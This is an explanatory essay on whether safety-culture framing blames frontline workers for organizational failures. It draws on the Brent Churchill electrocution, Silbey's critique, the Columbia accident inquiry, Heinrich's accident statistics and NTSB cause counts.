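# How talk of safety culture can blame frontline workers for organizational failures

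## What does it mean to blame workers in the name of culture?

Safety culture means the shared values, attitudes and practices that supposedly determine how seriously an organization takes safety. The term spread from the nuclear industry after the Chernobyl disaster of 1986, and regulators, investigators and managers now apply it to oil rigs, hospitals, building sites and spacecraft. Trade unionists and some sociologists argue that talk of culture, together with programmes that monitor workers' behaviour, draws attention to the attitudes of people who do dangerous work and away from the people who decide staffing, equipment and shift lengths. Defenders reply that culture is mainly the responsibility of senior management, and that official inquiries have used the idea to criticize executives. The dispute involves money as well as fairness, because telling a crew to be more careful usually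 costs less than enlarging it.

### The death of Brent Churchill

In *Behavioural safety schemes* (2002), the American union safety specialist Nancy Lessin makes the critics' case through the death of Brent Churchill, who repaired overhead power lines for Central Maine Power. On 12 December 1999, Churchill climbed a 30-foot pole without his rubber gloves and touched a line carrying 7,200 volts. Lessin reports that he had adequate training and that insulating gloves were available, but that he had slept for only five of the last sixty hours of his life. The company had cut its line crews and required overtime. Lessin considers his not wearing gloves a contributing cause, and understaffing, forced overtime and disregard of fatigue the root causes.

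The fullest record of the case, the Sun Journal's *The Death of a Lineman* (2000), differs from hers in some details. OSHA, the federal workplace safety regulator, found that Churchill had about five hours of broken sleep in 55½ hours and worked continuously for the last 28. Whether overtime was compulsory is also less clear than Lessin suggests. The company left linemen to judge whether they were fit to continue, and some had filed grievances over being sent home. But Churchill had told his family that a supervisor warned a man going off shift that he might be looking for a job when he came back. On Churchill's last morning, another lineman called to offer help, and a supervisor at a satellite office turned him down.

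Churchill's only partner was a meter reader. Churchill sent him to hit the pole that held the line's fuse, because a blown fuse would probably drop when the pole shook. The fuse stayed up, so the line was probably live. The meter reader told investigators that he reported this to Churchill and heard him answer "OK". Churchill, who was hard of hearing in one ear, then climbed and reached for the wire.

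Three managers and two linemen investigated the accident for the company. The managers wanted to list the skipped steps as "root" causes: wearing gloves, checking the fuse, testing the wire, and grounding. They said these were clear, while the effect of lost sleep was hard to measure. The linemen threatened to walk out, and eventually got fatigue and the unqualified partner listed as "major contributing factors". Lessin reverses this ranking. The disagreement was about which facts deserved action, since nobody disputed how the current reached him.

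Woods and Cook (1999) argue in *The New Look at Error, Safety, and Failure* that accidents in complex systems need several small failures to combine, each necessary but none sufficient alone. This helps explain why the evidence could not settle the ranking of causes. If they are right, the managers were partly right, since gloves might well have saved even an exhausted man, and the linemen were partly right too. Choosing one factor as *the* cause takes a further judgement, for example about what is easy to prove or what somebody could have changed.

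### Three descriptions and their remedies

| Description | Facts it rests on | Remedy it suggests | Who has to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| An unsafe act | Missing gloves, no test, no grounding | Retraining, reminders, discipline | Linemen and their direct supervisors |
| A poor safety culture | Reluctance to admit tiredness, patchy enforcement, a supervisor's threat | Encouragement to speak up, or a change in what managers reward | Linemen or managers, depending on whose habits the speaker means |
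| Staffing and scheduling | 28 hours' continuous work, no second lineman, an earlier layoff of 37 lineworkers | More linemen, work in pairs, limits on hours | Managers with a budget, regulators, legislators |

An unsafe act is a worker's action that somebody labels, usually afterwards, as the cause of an accident. Explaining an accident this way gives a short account with one person and one cause, which *A Tale of Two Stories* (Cook, Woods and Miller, 1997) calls a "first story."

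A cultural description can place responsibility on linemen or on managers, depending on what it includes. A colleague recalled that Churchill disliked saying he had had enough, because someone off duty would have to come in and might resent it. Taken alone, this describes linemen's habits and suggests a campaign among linemen. But the company had also stopped sending a safety specialist round the districts to make spot checks, and expected linemen to correct one another instead. Churchill thought this made no sense among people whose lives depended on staying on good terms. When the description includes that change, the culture is something managers created and are responsible for fixing.

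After Churchill's death, Central Maine Power issued a press release that stressed his errors and almost completely played down his hours and his unqualified partner, according to *Fatality on Storm Work* by Phinney (2007), a staff member of Churchill's union. Yet the company then agreed with the union to hire 20 more linemen, send them out in pairs on high-voltage work and require seven hours' rest after 17 hours' work, or after 24 in an emergency. Churchill's parents wanted similar rules in state law, so that no later contract could drop them. *Bill sets rules to protect utility line workers*, in the Bangor Daily News, reported that the company's spokesman called their bill "unnecessary". The bill failed in April 2001, according to the Maine State Legislature's history of *An Act to Establish the Lineworker Safety Act* (2001).

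### The basic terms

A frontline worker is someone who operates, maintains or directly supervises a hazardous system and has little say over its design, budget or staffing. Churchill was one, and so is a shift foreman who cannot hire anybody. Safety researchers say that such people work at the sharp end, in direct contact with the hazard. The managers, designers and regulators who set the conditions they work under are at the blunt end. In a hospital, the nurse is at the sharp end and the administrator is at the blunt end.

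Safety culture is harder to define. *Safety Culture*, a National Academies chapter on the offshore oil industry, collects several official definitions. Britain's Health and Safety Commission included values, attitudes, competencies and patterns of behaviour, while the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission described a collective commitment, by leaders and individuals, to put safety above competing goals. An example would be a crew in which a tired member can hand over a job without anyone holding it against him. *Seeking a scientific and pragmatic approach to safety culture* (Sherratt, Szabo and Hallowell, 2025) points out that researchers have never agreed on a definition, and argues that the field should drop the term because it has come to cover everything to do with safety and so identifies nothing in particular. The use of the term that matters for blame is culture framing, which means explaining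 a failure by the attitudes or habits of a group instead of by particular decisions, designs or incentives. "The linemen had got complacent" is an example, and so is "Head office only cared about costs" if the speaker doesn't name a decision.

In behaviour-based safety programmes, observers, who may be colleagues, check workers against a list of safe behaviours, and managers use feedback or rewards to change what the workers do. Lessin lists protective equipment, body position and staying out of the "line of fire" as typical items. An observer using such a list would have noted that Churchill wasn't wearing gloves, but would have had no place to record how long he had been awake.

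The hierarchy of controls ranks safety measures by how well they generally work. NIOSH's *Hierarchy of Controls*, from the US government's institute for research on workplace safety, has five levels:

1. elimination of the hazard
2. substitution of something safer
3. engineering controls, such as barriers and ventilation
4. administrative controls, such as training, rest breaks and rules
5. personal protective equipment

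The upper three require little from people once they are in place, while the lower two require continual effort from workers and their supervisors. Lessin describes an industrial laundry in Massachusetts that relied on an administrative control. Signs and training in three languages told workers never to reach into a jammed machine, but to stop it and call maintenance. Maintenance took between twenty minutes and two hours to come, the lost output counted against the worker, and workers who missed the daily quota could be fired. A guard that cut the power when opened would have been an engineering control, and it would have protected even workers in a hurry.

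The hierarchy supports the union side less than it might seem to in Churchill's case. Gloves are at the bottom, but rest breaks are only one level up. Disconnecting the line would have removed the hazard for the whole job, but that also depended on Churchill. A limit on hours has a practical advantage because a rested dispatcher can apply it, whereas the gloves depended on the exhausted man remembering them.

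### Cause, fault, answerability and punishment

"Blame" can mean that someone caused an outcome, has to answer for it, was at fault for it, or deserves punishment for it. The legal philosopher R. A. Duff, in *Legal and Moral Responsibility* (2009), distinguishes these with the example of a driver who runs into a parked car. The driver caused the damage, so he is answerable for it, meaning that the owner can demand an explanation. If he swerved to avoid a small boy, or his well-maintained steering suddenly failed, that explanation clears him of fault, but if he was not paying attention, he is at fault. Punishment requires more than fault. In English law, criminal damage requires intention or recklessness, so a driver who was merely careless is at fault but not guilty of that crime.

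Churchill's hand on the wire was a cause of his death, and the calls that twice got him out of bed and the size of the crew probably were too. Duff notes that moral philosophers commonly judge fault by control and knowledge. Churchill had some control over whether he wore gloves, though less after 28 hours' work than he would have had fresh, and it is unclear whether he knew the line was live. Managers controlled crew sizes and rest rules. Phinney records that several weeks earlier lineworkers had held two company-wide union meetings about cut corners and working without a trained partner, and had begun the formal process of changing the policy. That strengthens the case against the company, although the meetings alone don't show what any particular manager had heard.

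The family felt that no one ever answered for Churchill's death. He had hung from the pole for nearly an hour while his father begged people to bring him down. His father later wanted to ask the man in charge why he had waited for a ladder truck, but the man said he had been advised not to talk. State workers' compensation law ruled out a lawsuit. The Maine State Legislature's bill *An Act to Establish an Exemption to the Exclusivity Provisions* would let a lineworker's estate sue if the worker died after more than 24 consecutive hours of emergency storm work. The bill was backdated to the day before Churchill's death. The only punishment was a $7,000 fine, which OSHA imposed on the company for sending Churchill out without a second lineman. The company paid it and enclosed a letter of objection.

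No one could punish Churchill, and the company's statement expressed sadness, but his parents still thought it made him sound careless. Lupton and Warren (2016), in *Managing Without Blame*, give reasons to take that reaction seriously. One philosophical tradition treats blame as a mild sanction meant to improve behaviour, but people also blame historical figures and retired colleagues, whose behaviour nobody can now improve. Rival accounts treat blame as a response to a damaged relationship, a protest that someone broke a standard, or something emotional at its core. On any of these accounts, a company can blame a worker without disciplining him. Lupton and Warren also cite research on railways where drivers readily accepted that an error was theirs because no blame would follow. Investigators then looked less hard for failures in the system, and errors were still attributed to drivers who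 faced no punishment.

### A strong charge and a weak one

Explaining an accident by culture does not always mean blaming frontline workers. The National Academies cite several inquiries, including those into the Texas City refinery disaster and the Deepwater Horizon blowout, that criticized organizations for putting efficiency or shareholder value ahead of safety. The Texas City panel regarded top management as especially critical to culture. After Fukushima, investigators found the culture deficient at both the power company and its regulator. A critic could still claim that, whatever inquiries write about executives, the people retrained or dismissed are always lower in the organization. Testing that claim would require comparing each report's findings with what the organization changed afterwards and who lost a job.

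The weak form of the claim is that talk of culture makes blaming workers easier than it would otherwise be. Cases in which companies blamed workers do little to support this comparison, since employers evidently could do so without mentioning culture. In the findings reported by the Sun Journal, Central Maine Power faulted Churchill for skipping procedures and did not appeal to culture. Lessin herself traces the habit of blaming workers to the 1930s, when an insurance investigator working from supervisors' accident reports attributed 88 per cent of accidents to unsafe acts.

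The weak form would have better support if, in similar accidents, investigators who spoke of culture put more of the fault on workers than investigators who did not. Culture programmes that displaced spending on guards and staff would also be evidence. The National Academies relay a similar warning that behavioural programmes meant to improve culture should not shift responsibility from management to workers, or serve as a cheaper substitute for investment from the top. Sherratt and colleagues asked 516 people, mostly in the construction industry, what safety culture is, and the answers suggest how responsibility could shift. The intangible elements people named, such as shared commitment, applied to everyone up to senior executives, while the tangible ones centred on workers' conduct on site and whether they followed procedures. A company that tries to measure its culture may therefore end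 up measuring its workers. This is only suggestive, since the respondents chose to take part and the researchers do not claim that the results generalize.

The weak form would be less plausible if inquiries that used the idea of culture examined decisions higher up the organization than inquiries that used the idea of human error, or if culture programmes tended to bring better equipment and larger crews. A fall in accusations against workers would be harder to interpret. *The Unintended Consequences of No Blame Ideology for Incident Investigation* (Sherratt et al., 2023) analysed 34 simulated interviews by construction safety experts and found that some interviewers were so reluctant to blame anyone that they avoided asking about people's decisions and faulted paperwork and procedures instead. In such an investigation, whoever set the staffing may escape blame along with the workers.

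## How can talk of culture put responsibility on the lowest-level workers?

The MIT sociologist Susan Silbey made the fullest academic case for the critics' charge in *Taming Prometheus* (2009). She reviewed two decades of writing on safety culture and argued that people who recommend it are also deciding who is responsible for accidents, whether they mean to or not. Such talk often turns attention to low-level workers, she writes, although "it need not". Because her claim is about a tendency, it can't be settled by a single case, such as an inquiry that used the word "culture" against executives or a company that used it against its mechanics.

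### Three meanings of culture

Silbey sorts writers by how they define culture. Many treat it as a causal attitude, meaning values and beliefs that make people behave safely or unsafely. She quotes Zhang and colleagues, who in 2002 summarized dozens of definitions as the priority that everyone at every level gives to safety, and a readiness to "commit to personal responsibility" for it. Researchers who take this view usually measure culture with questionnaires.

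Others treat culture as something designers can build into an organization. They study "high-reliability organizations", such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control, and credit their safety to backup systems, constant training and letting the people nearest a problem decide what to do. Silbey finds this less crude, but objects that these scholars still tend to assume everyone in an organization shares the same norms. She relies here on Scott Sagan, who obtained secret records of near misses with American nuclear weapons and found that rivalry between groups and fear of publicity had led the military to hide information about what went wrong. One near miss came from a backup measure. The Air Force kept bombers flying with nuclear weapons so that the country could always retaliate, and in 1968 one crashed in Greenland, setting off the conventional explosives in all four of its bombs.

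Silbey herself sees culture as emergent and indeterminate. People make it as they work and argue over what things mean, so no manager can install it or be sure of its effects. One of her examples is an oil leak in California's Guadalupe Dunes that lasted 38 years. The agencies had prepared for sudden spills and had no category for a slow one. An attitude survey would probably have missed this gap, since the leak could go unnoticed without anybody being careless.

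*How safety culture can make us think* (Le Coze, 2019) describes a similar split between functionalist and interpretive views of safety culture in a first wave of debate, from around 1990 to the mid-2000s. Functionalists treat culture as something an organization has and managers can change, while interpretive researchers treat it as something the organization's members do.

Silbey's complaint about low-level workers is mainly against people who treat culture as an attitude.

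### A return to individual fault?

Silbey also argues that for much of the nineteenth century, the cost of an injury fell on whoever had been imprudent. Workers' compensation, insurance, regulation and trade unions then spread that cost across firms and society, and gave powerful institutions a reason to prevent accidents. Fire insurers, for example, set up a laboratory to test household appliances. From the 1980s, American governments and courts dismantled much of this system, and talk of safety culture grew at the same time. Silbey sees this talk as a possible return to individual responsibility, at a time when the technology is more dangerous. Sociologists use "responsibilization" to mean persuading people to accept, as a personal duty, risks that institutions used to carry.

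She says that deregulation and the interest in culture suit each other and rose together, but not that deregulation caused the interest. Her evidence is a count of references in newspapers, magazines and journals. She found none before 1980, 570 in the 1990s and more than 2,250 between 2000 and 2007. Other explanations also fit this growth, including a fashion among consultants, and she doesn't report correcting for the growth of the databases she searched.

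Norway doesn't fit this history well, because the state there used the idea of culture to ask more of companies. In 2002 its petroleum regulations began to require companies to have a "sound health, safety and environment culture". *Regulating the Intangible*, a qualitative study of how the regulator and the companies saw this rule, found that it could have positive effects.

The older system also protected managers. Workers' compensation law stopped Brent Churchill's family from suing Central Maine Power. A scheme that pays regardless of fault spares both the worker and the person who set the rota from blame. Silbey concedes that the old arrangements were imperfect. Her argument about what happens inside organizations doesn't depend on the history, and it is the stronger part of her case.

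### From a definition to a culprit

Suppose that Central Maine Power had run a culture programme the year before Churchill died. In a questionnaire, many linemen say they would rather carry on than get a colleague out of bed. Their score for "speaking up" is low, so the company runs a half-day course about admitting fatigue, and every lineman signs the attendance sheet. Then a man who has had five hours' sleep in two days climbs a pole without his gloves. The company can show that it taught him to hand over the job and that he didn't, so the obvious response is to repeat the course.

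Nobody in this story acted in bad faith. But the questionnaire had no question about how many linemen the company had laid off, and nobody who could hire more took the course.

Silbey doesn't number her steps, and she implies the fourth one below more than she argues for it, but her case comes to roughly this:

1. Writers on safety culture define it as attitudes and habits that everyone in an organization shares.
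2. Organizations measure it by asking individual employees what they think.
3. They try to improve it by changing what those employees think.
4. When an accident follows, they conclude that employees failed to absorb the message.
5. Budgets, staffing and the authority to stop work don't come up at any of these stages, so they get less scrutiny than they would have had if nobody had mentioned culture.

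If all five hold, responsibility ends up with the people who have the least authority.

**Shared attitudes.** The claim about definitions is only half right. In *The constitution and effects of safety culture as an object*, Henriqson, Schuler and colleagues (2014) found three recurring assertions in research and official guidance from aviation, nuclear power and healthcare: that safety is the core value, that it needs managers' commitment, and that it needs workers' commitment. The UN's civil aviation agency, for instance, places "ultimate responsibility" for sound safety practices on directors and management. The psychologist James Reason went further in *Managing the Risks of Organizational Accidents* (1997). He argued that shared practices shape an organization's culture more than shared values do, and that most effective remedies belong to technical managers and regulators, because they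 concern the conditions in which people work. Silbey quotes this book among works that treat culture as an attitude, which seems unfair to Reason.

The weak point in these definitions is the word "shared". Henriqson and colleagues cite a study by Richter and Koch, who looked for a unifying safety culture and found three distinct ones. Managers there stressed machining time and wastage in one setting and safety in another. Defining culture as agreement leaves out this kind of conflict, so budget pressures can be excluded from the start. In *There is safety in power, or power in safety*, Dekker and Nyce argue more broadly that safety researchers have largely neglected power, even though it is deeply involved in organizational accidents. Stian Antonsen, a researcher whom Henriqson and colleagues quote, thinks culture and power are so intertwined that nobody should study culture without also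 studying power.

Silbey is right that researchers often measure culture through individual answers, but employees can use a survey to describe their managers as well as themselves. The National Academies' *Emerging Hazards in Commercial Aviation* describes a staff survey at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator. One respondent, a safety engineer whom the agency had excluded from certifying the Boeing 737 Max 8, described a military-style hierarchy in which junior staff could give opinions when asked but otherwise had to "sit down and shut up". The results reached the press, and Congress then required a survey every year. So it matters whether the questions let people describe their bosses, and whether anyone above those bosses sees the answers. A company that writes its own questionnaire and keeps the results to itself can prevent both.

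Andrew Hopkins, an Australian expert on industrial disasters, gives the most direct support for the third step. *Safety culture or safety behavior?* (2018), a post about his work on the blog Understanding Society, quotes his complaint that companies spend heavily on changing how "operatives, foremen and supervisory staff" think and feel about safety, often with disappointing results. All of these people work on or near the front line. Hopkins instead wants an organizational structure that monitors compliance with procedure, but this could burden workers just as much unless somebody also monitors whether managers follow the procedures meant for them.

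Hopkins bases his complaint on long experience rather than on a count of the recommendations in culture programmes, sorted by who has to carry them out. Nobody seems to have published such a count, even in 2025 or 2026. *Building bridges between safety culture science and practice* (Steijn, van der Beek and Groeneweg, 2024) covers a related subject, the gap between the programmes that companies run and the research on what works.

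The evidence is thinnest for the claim that talk of culture puts blame on workers after the next accident, and two of Silbey's own examples don't fit it well. After the gas leak at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal in 1984, a spokesman for the American chemical industry pointed to differences in "safety culture" between the United States and other countries. Eight months later a similar accident happened at the company's plant in West Virginia, where inspectors then found hundreds of violations. The spokesman had used culture to shift blame onto a country rather than onto the plant's workers in particular.

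Her other example is the Clapham Junction rail crash of 1988, in which 35 people died. She says that the judge aimed his recommendations at labourers, and quotes a call for better recruiting and training and "an end to excessive overtime". Only managers can recruit people or stop relying on overtime, so the quotation suggests the opposite. (Her reference for it is a newspaper article from 1986, so something has also gone wrong with the citation.)

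David Collinson's study of North Sea oil installations, which Henriqson and colleagues cite, comes closer to the fourth step. The company officially encouraged open communication, but it also tied safety to performance assessments, and supervisors often responded by blaming and penalizing individuals. The assessments, rather than the talk of culture, may have caused the harm. Henriqson and colleagues also cite research by Edwards and Jabs on how the prospect of lawsuits encourages organizations to document their training and audits as proof of a good culture. In a case like the imaginary one above, the company could defend itself by using the attendance sheet as evidence against the man who signed it.

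As a rule of thumb, FAA guidance (2020) advises leaders with one poor performer to look at how that employee can improve, and leaders with a workplace full of them to look at themselves. But after a single accident, there may be only one poor performer to look at. A better test, from Reason's *Achieving a safe culture* (1998), is whether the same kind of accident keeps happening to different people. If it does, the causes must lie at least partly in the workplace. To apply this test, an investigator has to look at other accidents as well.

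Silbey's main example gives mixed support to the last step of the argument, that talk of safety culture draws attention away from budgets and staffing. After the 2005 explosion at BP's Texas City refinery, which killed 15 people, BP named worker fatigue as a root cause. An independent panel agreed that fatigue mattered but attributed it to managers, who had met production targets through routine overtime when they could have hired more people. By Silbey's account, BP had also been reassured by falling rates of individual injury, which were a poor guide to the design and maintenance of the plant. Her reading of BP fits her argument, but the panel's report counts against it, because the panel used the phrase "safety culture" more than 390 times in about 150 pages and still put responsibility on the corporate board.

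### The Columbia inquiry

On 1 February 2003 the space shuttle Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth, killing its crew of seven. Insulating foam had struck the left wing shortly after launch, and during re-entry hot air entered the wing through the damage. Investigators made culture a large part of their explanation, and they directed that criticism almost entirely at NASA's leadership and structure.

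The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) opens its chapter on organizational causes by warning that many investigators find the part that broke and the person most closely connected with it, and their remedy is to fix the part and replace or retrain the person. The board defined safety culture as characteristics and attitudes "promoted by its leaders and internalized by its members". By that definition, if members have internalized something bad, investigators should first ask what their leaders promoted.

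The board judged safety practices on the shop floor to be effective and found the faults higher in the organization. NASA's safety offices depended on the programmes they were meant to oversee for much of their money. The shuttle programme manager, who was responsible for overall safety, had a safety staff of one. At the Johnson Space Center, one official held four overlapping safety roles, so the roles could not act as checks on one another. Funding, staffing and authority, which Silbey expects talk of culture to leave out, were all central to the board's account of a broken safety culture.

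The board treated the engineers the same way. Those assessing the foam strike asked for images of the wing, but managers refused, so the engineers had to prove the shuttle was in danger without the pictures that might have shown it. Other engineers sent worried emails that never reached the managers running the mission. Silbey describes how people low in a hierarchy often hold critical information but can't get anyone above them to believe it.

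An investigator looking for an unsafe act in the Columbia accident could have pointed to the Boeing engineers in Houston who estimated the damage to the shuttle. They used a tool called Crater, although the foam was 400 times larger than the objects Crater was designed for, and they didn't ask more experienced colleagues in California for help. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board recorded this as a crucial failure, but then asked why inexperienced people were doing the work. Boeing had recently moved the job from California to Houston, and few of the experienced engineers were willing to relocate. The shuttle programme's own risk assessment, completed in October 2002, had predicted that the move would make missions riskier until the end of 2003. The board recommended an independent engineering authority with control over technical requirements and any waivers from them, which a course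 on attitudes could not have provided.

Other investigators have used the idea of safety culture in a similar way. According to a summary by OHS Insider, a trade publication, the US Chemical Safety Board found that bonus schemes gave little weight to preventing major accidents before the Deepwater Horizon blowout, and that boards of directors were not engaged enough with preventing them. *How Boeing’s organisational failures contributed to 737 MAX crashes* (2024), an article from the Australian safety institute AIHS, reports that an expert panel found a disconnect over safety culture between Boeing's senior managers and the rest of the company.

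These cases show that the fifth step isn't inevitable, and Silbey never said it was. They are also unusual. The Columbia board had 13 members and a staff of more than 120, and was independent of NASA. It also consulted the social science of accidents, including theories that Silbey discusses. A safety manager running a culture programme has none of this, and reports to the people who set the budget. Silbey's argument is most plausible for internal programmes, while the best evidence against it comes from public inquiries into disasters. The tendency she describes could be common inside companies even if it is rare in famous reports.

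Directing the criticism upwards doesn't guarantee that anyone will be held responsible, either. In its formal statement of organizational causes, the Columbia board listed the shuttle programme's history, years of tight resources, schedule pressure and the lack of an agreed national vision. It added that harmful cultural traits "were allowed to develop", without saying who had allowed them. Silbey worries that responsibility can end up in "a cultural ether, everywhere or nowhere", and that when culture proves too elusive to blame, operator error is always available as an explanation.

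## Why do investigations so often stop at the worker?

People blamed accidents on operator error long before anyone spoke of safety culture. Lessin traces the habit of blaming workers to the claim that unsafe acts cause 88 per cent of accidents. The figure comes from *Industrial Accident Prevention* (1931) by Herbert William Heinrich, an assistant superintendent at the Travelers insurance company in Connecticut. Heinrich attributed another 10 per cent to unsafe machinery or physical conditions, and 2 per cent to causes that nobody could have prevented. Behaviour-based safety programmes grew out of his work.

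### How Heinrich arrived at 88 per cent

Heinrich used 75,000 cases, 12,000 taken at random from insurers' closed claims and 63,000 from plant owners' records. He gave each accident a single cause, either personal or mechanical. If a tired worker put his hand into an unguarded press, Heinrich had to blame either an unsafe act or an unsafe machine.

The most detailed critique is *Reviewing Heinrich* (2011) by Fred Manuele, a safety engineer and former consultant. It compares Heinrich's figure with studies in Pennsylvania that allowed an accident to have several causes. Among 91,773 cases reported there in 1953, hazardous conditions contributed to 92 per cent of the nonfatal injuries and unsafe acts to 93 per cent. If nearly every accident involves both, a split of 88 to 10 mostly reflects how the analyst chose between them. Heinrich knew of studies like this but still assigned each accident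 a single cause.

Heinrich's records were also poor evidence about causes. Manuele says that insurance claim forms rarely had a place to enter causes. In Safety+Health's *Examining the foundation*, the consultant Judith Erickson says that some of the supervisors who wrote the accident reports "had a stake in blaming the employee". James Howe, a former health and safety official at the United Auto Workers, thinks Heinrich was "probably accurately reporting bad data". The original files are lost, so nobody can check. Dan Petersen, who co-wrote a fifth edition of Heinrich's book, said he and his co-author had to rely entirely on the earlier editions.

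Manuele's preferred figure is not much better supported. He endorses a rule associated with the quality expert W. Edwards Deming, that 85 per cent of problems belong to the system and 15 per cent to the worker, and says his review of more than 1,700 incident reports led him to a similar conclusion. But he also says about 80 per cent of those reports had inadequate information about causes.

Heinrich wrote that employers should eliminate both human and technical causes as far as possible, and his early work strongly emphasized physical safeguards. Later he gave more weight to unsafe acts. Even if the 88 per cent figure were right, training would not necessarily be the best remedy, since a guard on a press also protects a careless worker. Heinrich blurred this point when he wrote that methods of control "must be directed toward man failure".

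Busch (2019) defends Heinrich's reputation in *Heinrich's Local Rationality*, a master's thesis at Lund University. He examines critics from the "new view" of accidents, who try to understand why an action made sense to the person at the time. He finds that they rarely try to understand Heinrich in this way, that they quote him selectively, and that a new movement may have needed a villain. This is a fair complaint about the critics, but it doesn't support Heinrich's figure. Thomas Krause, a leading promoter of behaviour-based safety who had published a similar figure in 1990, wrote in 2005 that dividing causes into behaviour and equipment was not useful and could be harmful.

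### The accident triangle

Heinrich also estimated that of every 330 accidents, 300 cause no injury, 29 cause minor injuries and one causes a major injury. Safety managers usually draw this as a triangle with the major injury at the top. Many of them inferred that reducing the small mishaps at the bottom would reduce deaths in proportion. On that view, correcting a worker's everyday slips also helps prevent disasters.

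The triangle doesn't support this. By a "major injury" Heinrich meant any case reported to an insurer or a state compensation commissioner, so most were far less serious than a death. He also kept changing what the 330 accidents had in common. In the first edition they all had the same cause, but by the third, without explanation, they were of the same kind and involved the same person. Manuele imagines a building worker who steps backwards into an unguarded opening on the tenth floor. According to Heinrich's ratio, he would have ten chances in eleven of escaping unhurt.

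American insurance data show a similar pattern. Manuele cites figures showing that from 1999 to 2003, claims worth $10,000 to $50,000 fell only about a third as much as claims under $2,000, and claims above $50,000 fell about a fifth as much. Cost is a rough measure of severity, but minor injuries clearly fell faster than serious ones.

A more recent explanation is that deaths tend to come from different hazards than minor injuries do. *Balanced approach to serious injury and fatality prevention* (Bayona, Hallowell and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence that serious injuries and deaths happen when a large amount of energy escapes control. It sets the threshold at 1,500 joules and gives examples including suspended loads, vehicles moving near people on foot, and falls from more than four feet. A worker can cut his hand many times without encountering any of these. The researchers count how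 many such hazards have a "direct control", a safeguard that still works if somebody makes an unrelated mistake. Disconnecting the power and locking the switch qualifies, but a reminder to be careful does not.

In an analysis of field assessments and injury records from 31 utility and construction organizations, those that controlled more of their high-energy hazards had lower rates of serious injury and death over long periods. But firms with lower injury rates in the past also went on to hold better safety briefings and expose their workers to fewer high-energy hazards. So the ordinary injury rate partly indicates how well a firm manages danger, even though it counts a death and a cut hand as one incident each. Still, a firm can't assume that lowering the rate by preventing cuts will also prevent deaths. BP made this kind of mistake when it trusted its injury rate before the Texas City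 explosion.

### Why inquiries end with a person

People who have never heard of Heinrich also stop at the worker, so his influence can't be the whole explanation. Another reason is hindsight bias, the tendency of people who know an outcome to judge it more foreseeable than it was. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated it in 1975 in *Hindsight ≠ foresight*. He gave Israeli students a short account of a real event, such as the war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814, and asked them how likely each of four outcomes had been. One group read only the account. Four others also read a final sentence saying which outcome had happened, and for three of those groups the sentence was false.

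Students who didn't know the result gave a British victory a 34 per cent chance on average, while those told that the British had won gave it 57 per cent. Fischhoff made 24 such comparisons across six versions of the experiment. The reported outcome seemed more likely every time, by an average of 10.8 percentage points, and its odds roughly doubled. Knowing the result also changed which facts seemed important. The fact that British officers learned caution "only after sharp reverses" mattered more to students told of a British victory than to those told of a Gurkha one. In a second experiment Fischhoff asked students to answer as if they didn't know what had happened, and they still overestimated what they would have known.

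FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online catalogue of replications, lists one successful attempt to repeat this work and two failed ones. The successful attempt was a 2021 study with 890 participants that repeated the second experiment, and the failed ones date from 2024 and 2025.

Hindsight bias, if real, could make the fuse that stayed up on Brent Churchill's pole look like an obvious warning. But it could also make a manager's decision to lay off linemen look reckless, so it doesn't fully explain why blame falls on workers rather than managers. Timing probably explains the rest. Reason (1990) argues in *The contribution of latent human failures to the breakdown of complex systems* that several disasters began with human failures committed long before anyone could recognize an emergency. An investigator has to search for those failures, whereas the operator's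 action is usually close to the injury in time and place.

Another reason is attribution error, the tendency to explain what others do by their character and to underrate the situation they were in. Reiman and Rollenhagen, who write about safety management, list it with hindsight bias among the reasons a mistaken theory of safety may survive even a major accident. Heinrich built this kind of explanation into his domino model of accidents, in which the first domino was "ancestry and social environment", the second was "fault of person", and the third was the unsafe act or mechanical hazard. Other writers went further and claimed that a few "accident-prone" individuals have most of the accidents, an idea that *Occupational Safety and Workmens Compensation*, a chapter in a compendium on workers' compensation, describes as largely discredited.

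Investigators also need a rule for when to stop, because every cause has causes of its own. In practice, they often stop at something familiar that they know how to fix. Heinrich recommended this, saying that the analysis should stop at "the first proximate and most easily prevented cause" when choosing a remedy.

Manuele describes a death that shows how much an investigation's findings depend on where it stops. A worker entered an enclosed area without first testing for gas, though the rules required it, and a leak killed him. An investigator who stops there will recommend retraining. One who asks why he skipped the test will find that supervisors tolerated it. One who asks why the alarm also failed will find that the detection system was old, that management had decided not to replace it despite an auditor's advice, and that the maintenance staff had been cut by one-third. Manuele starts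 with management and calls these deficiencies in the organization's culture, so he uses the word "culture" to include decisions about spending. The investigator could go on to examine the shareholders or the gas-detector market, but at some point further inquiry would stop being useful.

*Perspectives on Human Error*, by Woods and Cook, describes how people with a stake in a system usually say that erratic frontline workers undermined a system that otherwise worked as designed. This explanation suits them because it lets them leave the design alone.

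Money can also be a reason to blame the worker, because the supervisor who writes the report can retrain one person or repost a procedure without asking for funds. One critic of Heinrich told Safety+Health about an insurance broker who told managers in a sales pitch that unsafe acts cause 85 to 95 per cent of accidents. The critic worried that managers who believed this would buy insurance and do nothing else. This is only an anecdote, and insurers also have an interest in preventing claims, as the fire insurers in Silbey's history did. The employer's interest is clearer when the investigator works for the employer.

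### What investigation reports cite

Independent investigators seem to stop at the worker less often than critics suppose. In *On the Prevalence of Organizational Factors in Recent U.S. Transportation Accidents*, Holloway and Johnson counted the causes in all 114 major accident reports that the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) adopted between 1996 and 2004. The reports covered aviation, rail, roads, shipping, pipelines and hazardous materials. Each researcher classified the causes separately, so the results are ranges.

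| Type of cause | Share of all causes | Share of reports citing it |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals | 31–32% | 59–67% |
| Organizations, including regulators | 49–50% | 77–83% |
| Equipment and design | 16–17% | 41–46% |

Only 15 or 16 reports cited individuals but no organization, while 33 or 40 did the reverse. Holloway and Johnson had also counted all maintenance failures as individual ones, which biased the count against their own conclusion.

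The ranking of causes is less reassuring, because investigators can examine an organization thoroughly and still put the driver first. The NTSB separates "probable causes" from "contributing factors". In the 21 road accident reports, human error made up 43 to 45 per cent of the probable causes but only 17 to 22 per cent of the contributing factors. Company failures made up 16 to 24 per cent of the probable causes and 27 to 30 per cent of the contributing factors. Central Maine Power's managers and linemen had argued over the same kind of ranking.

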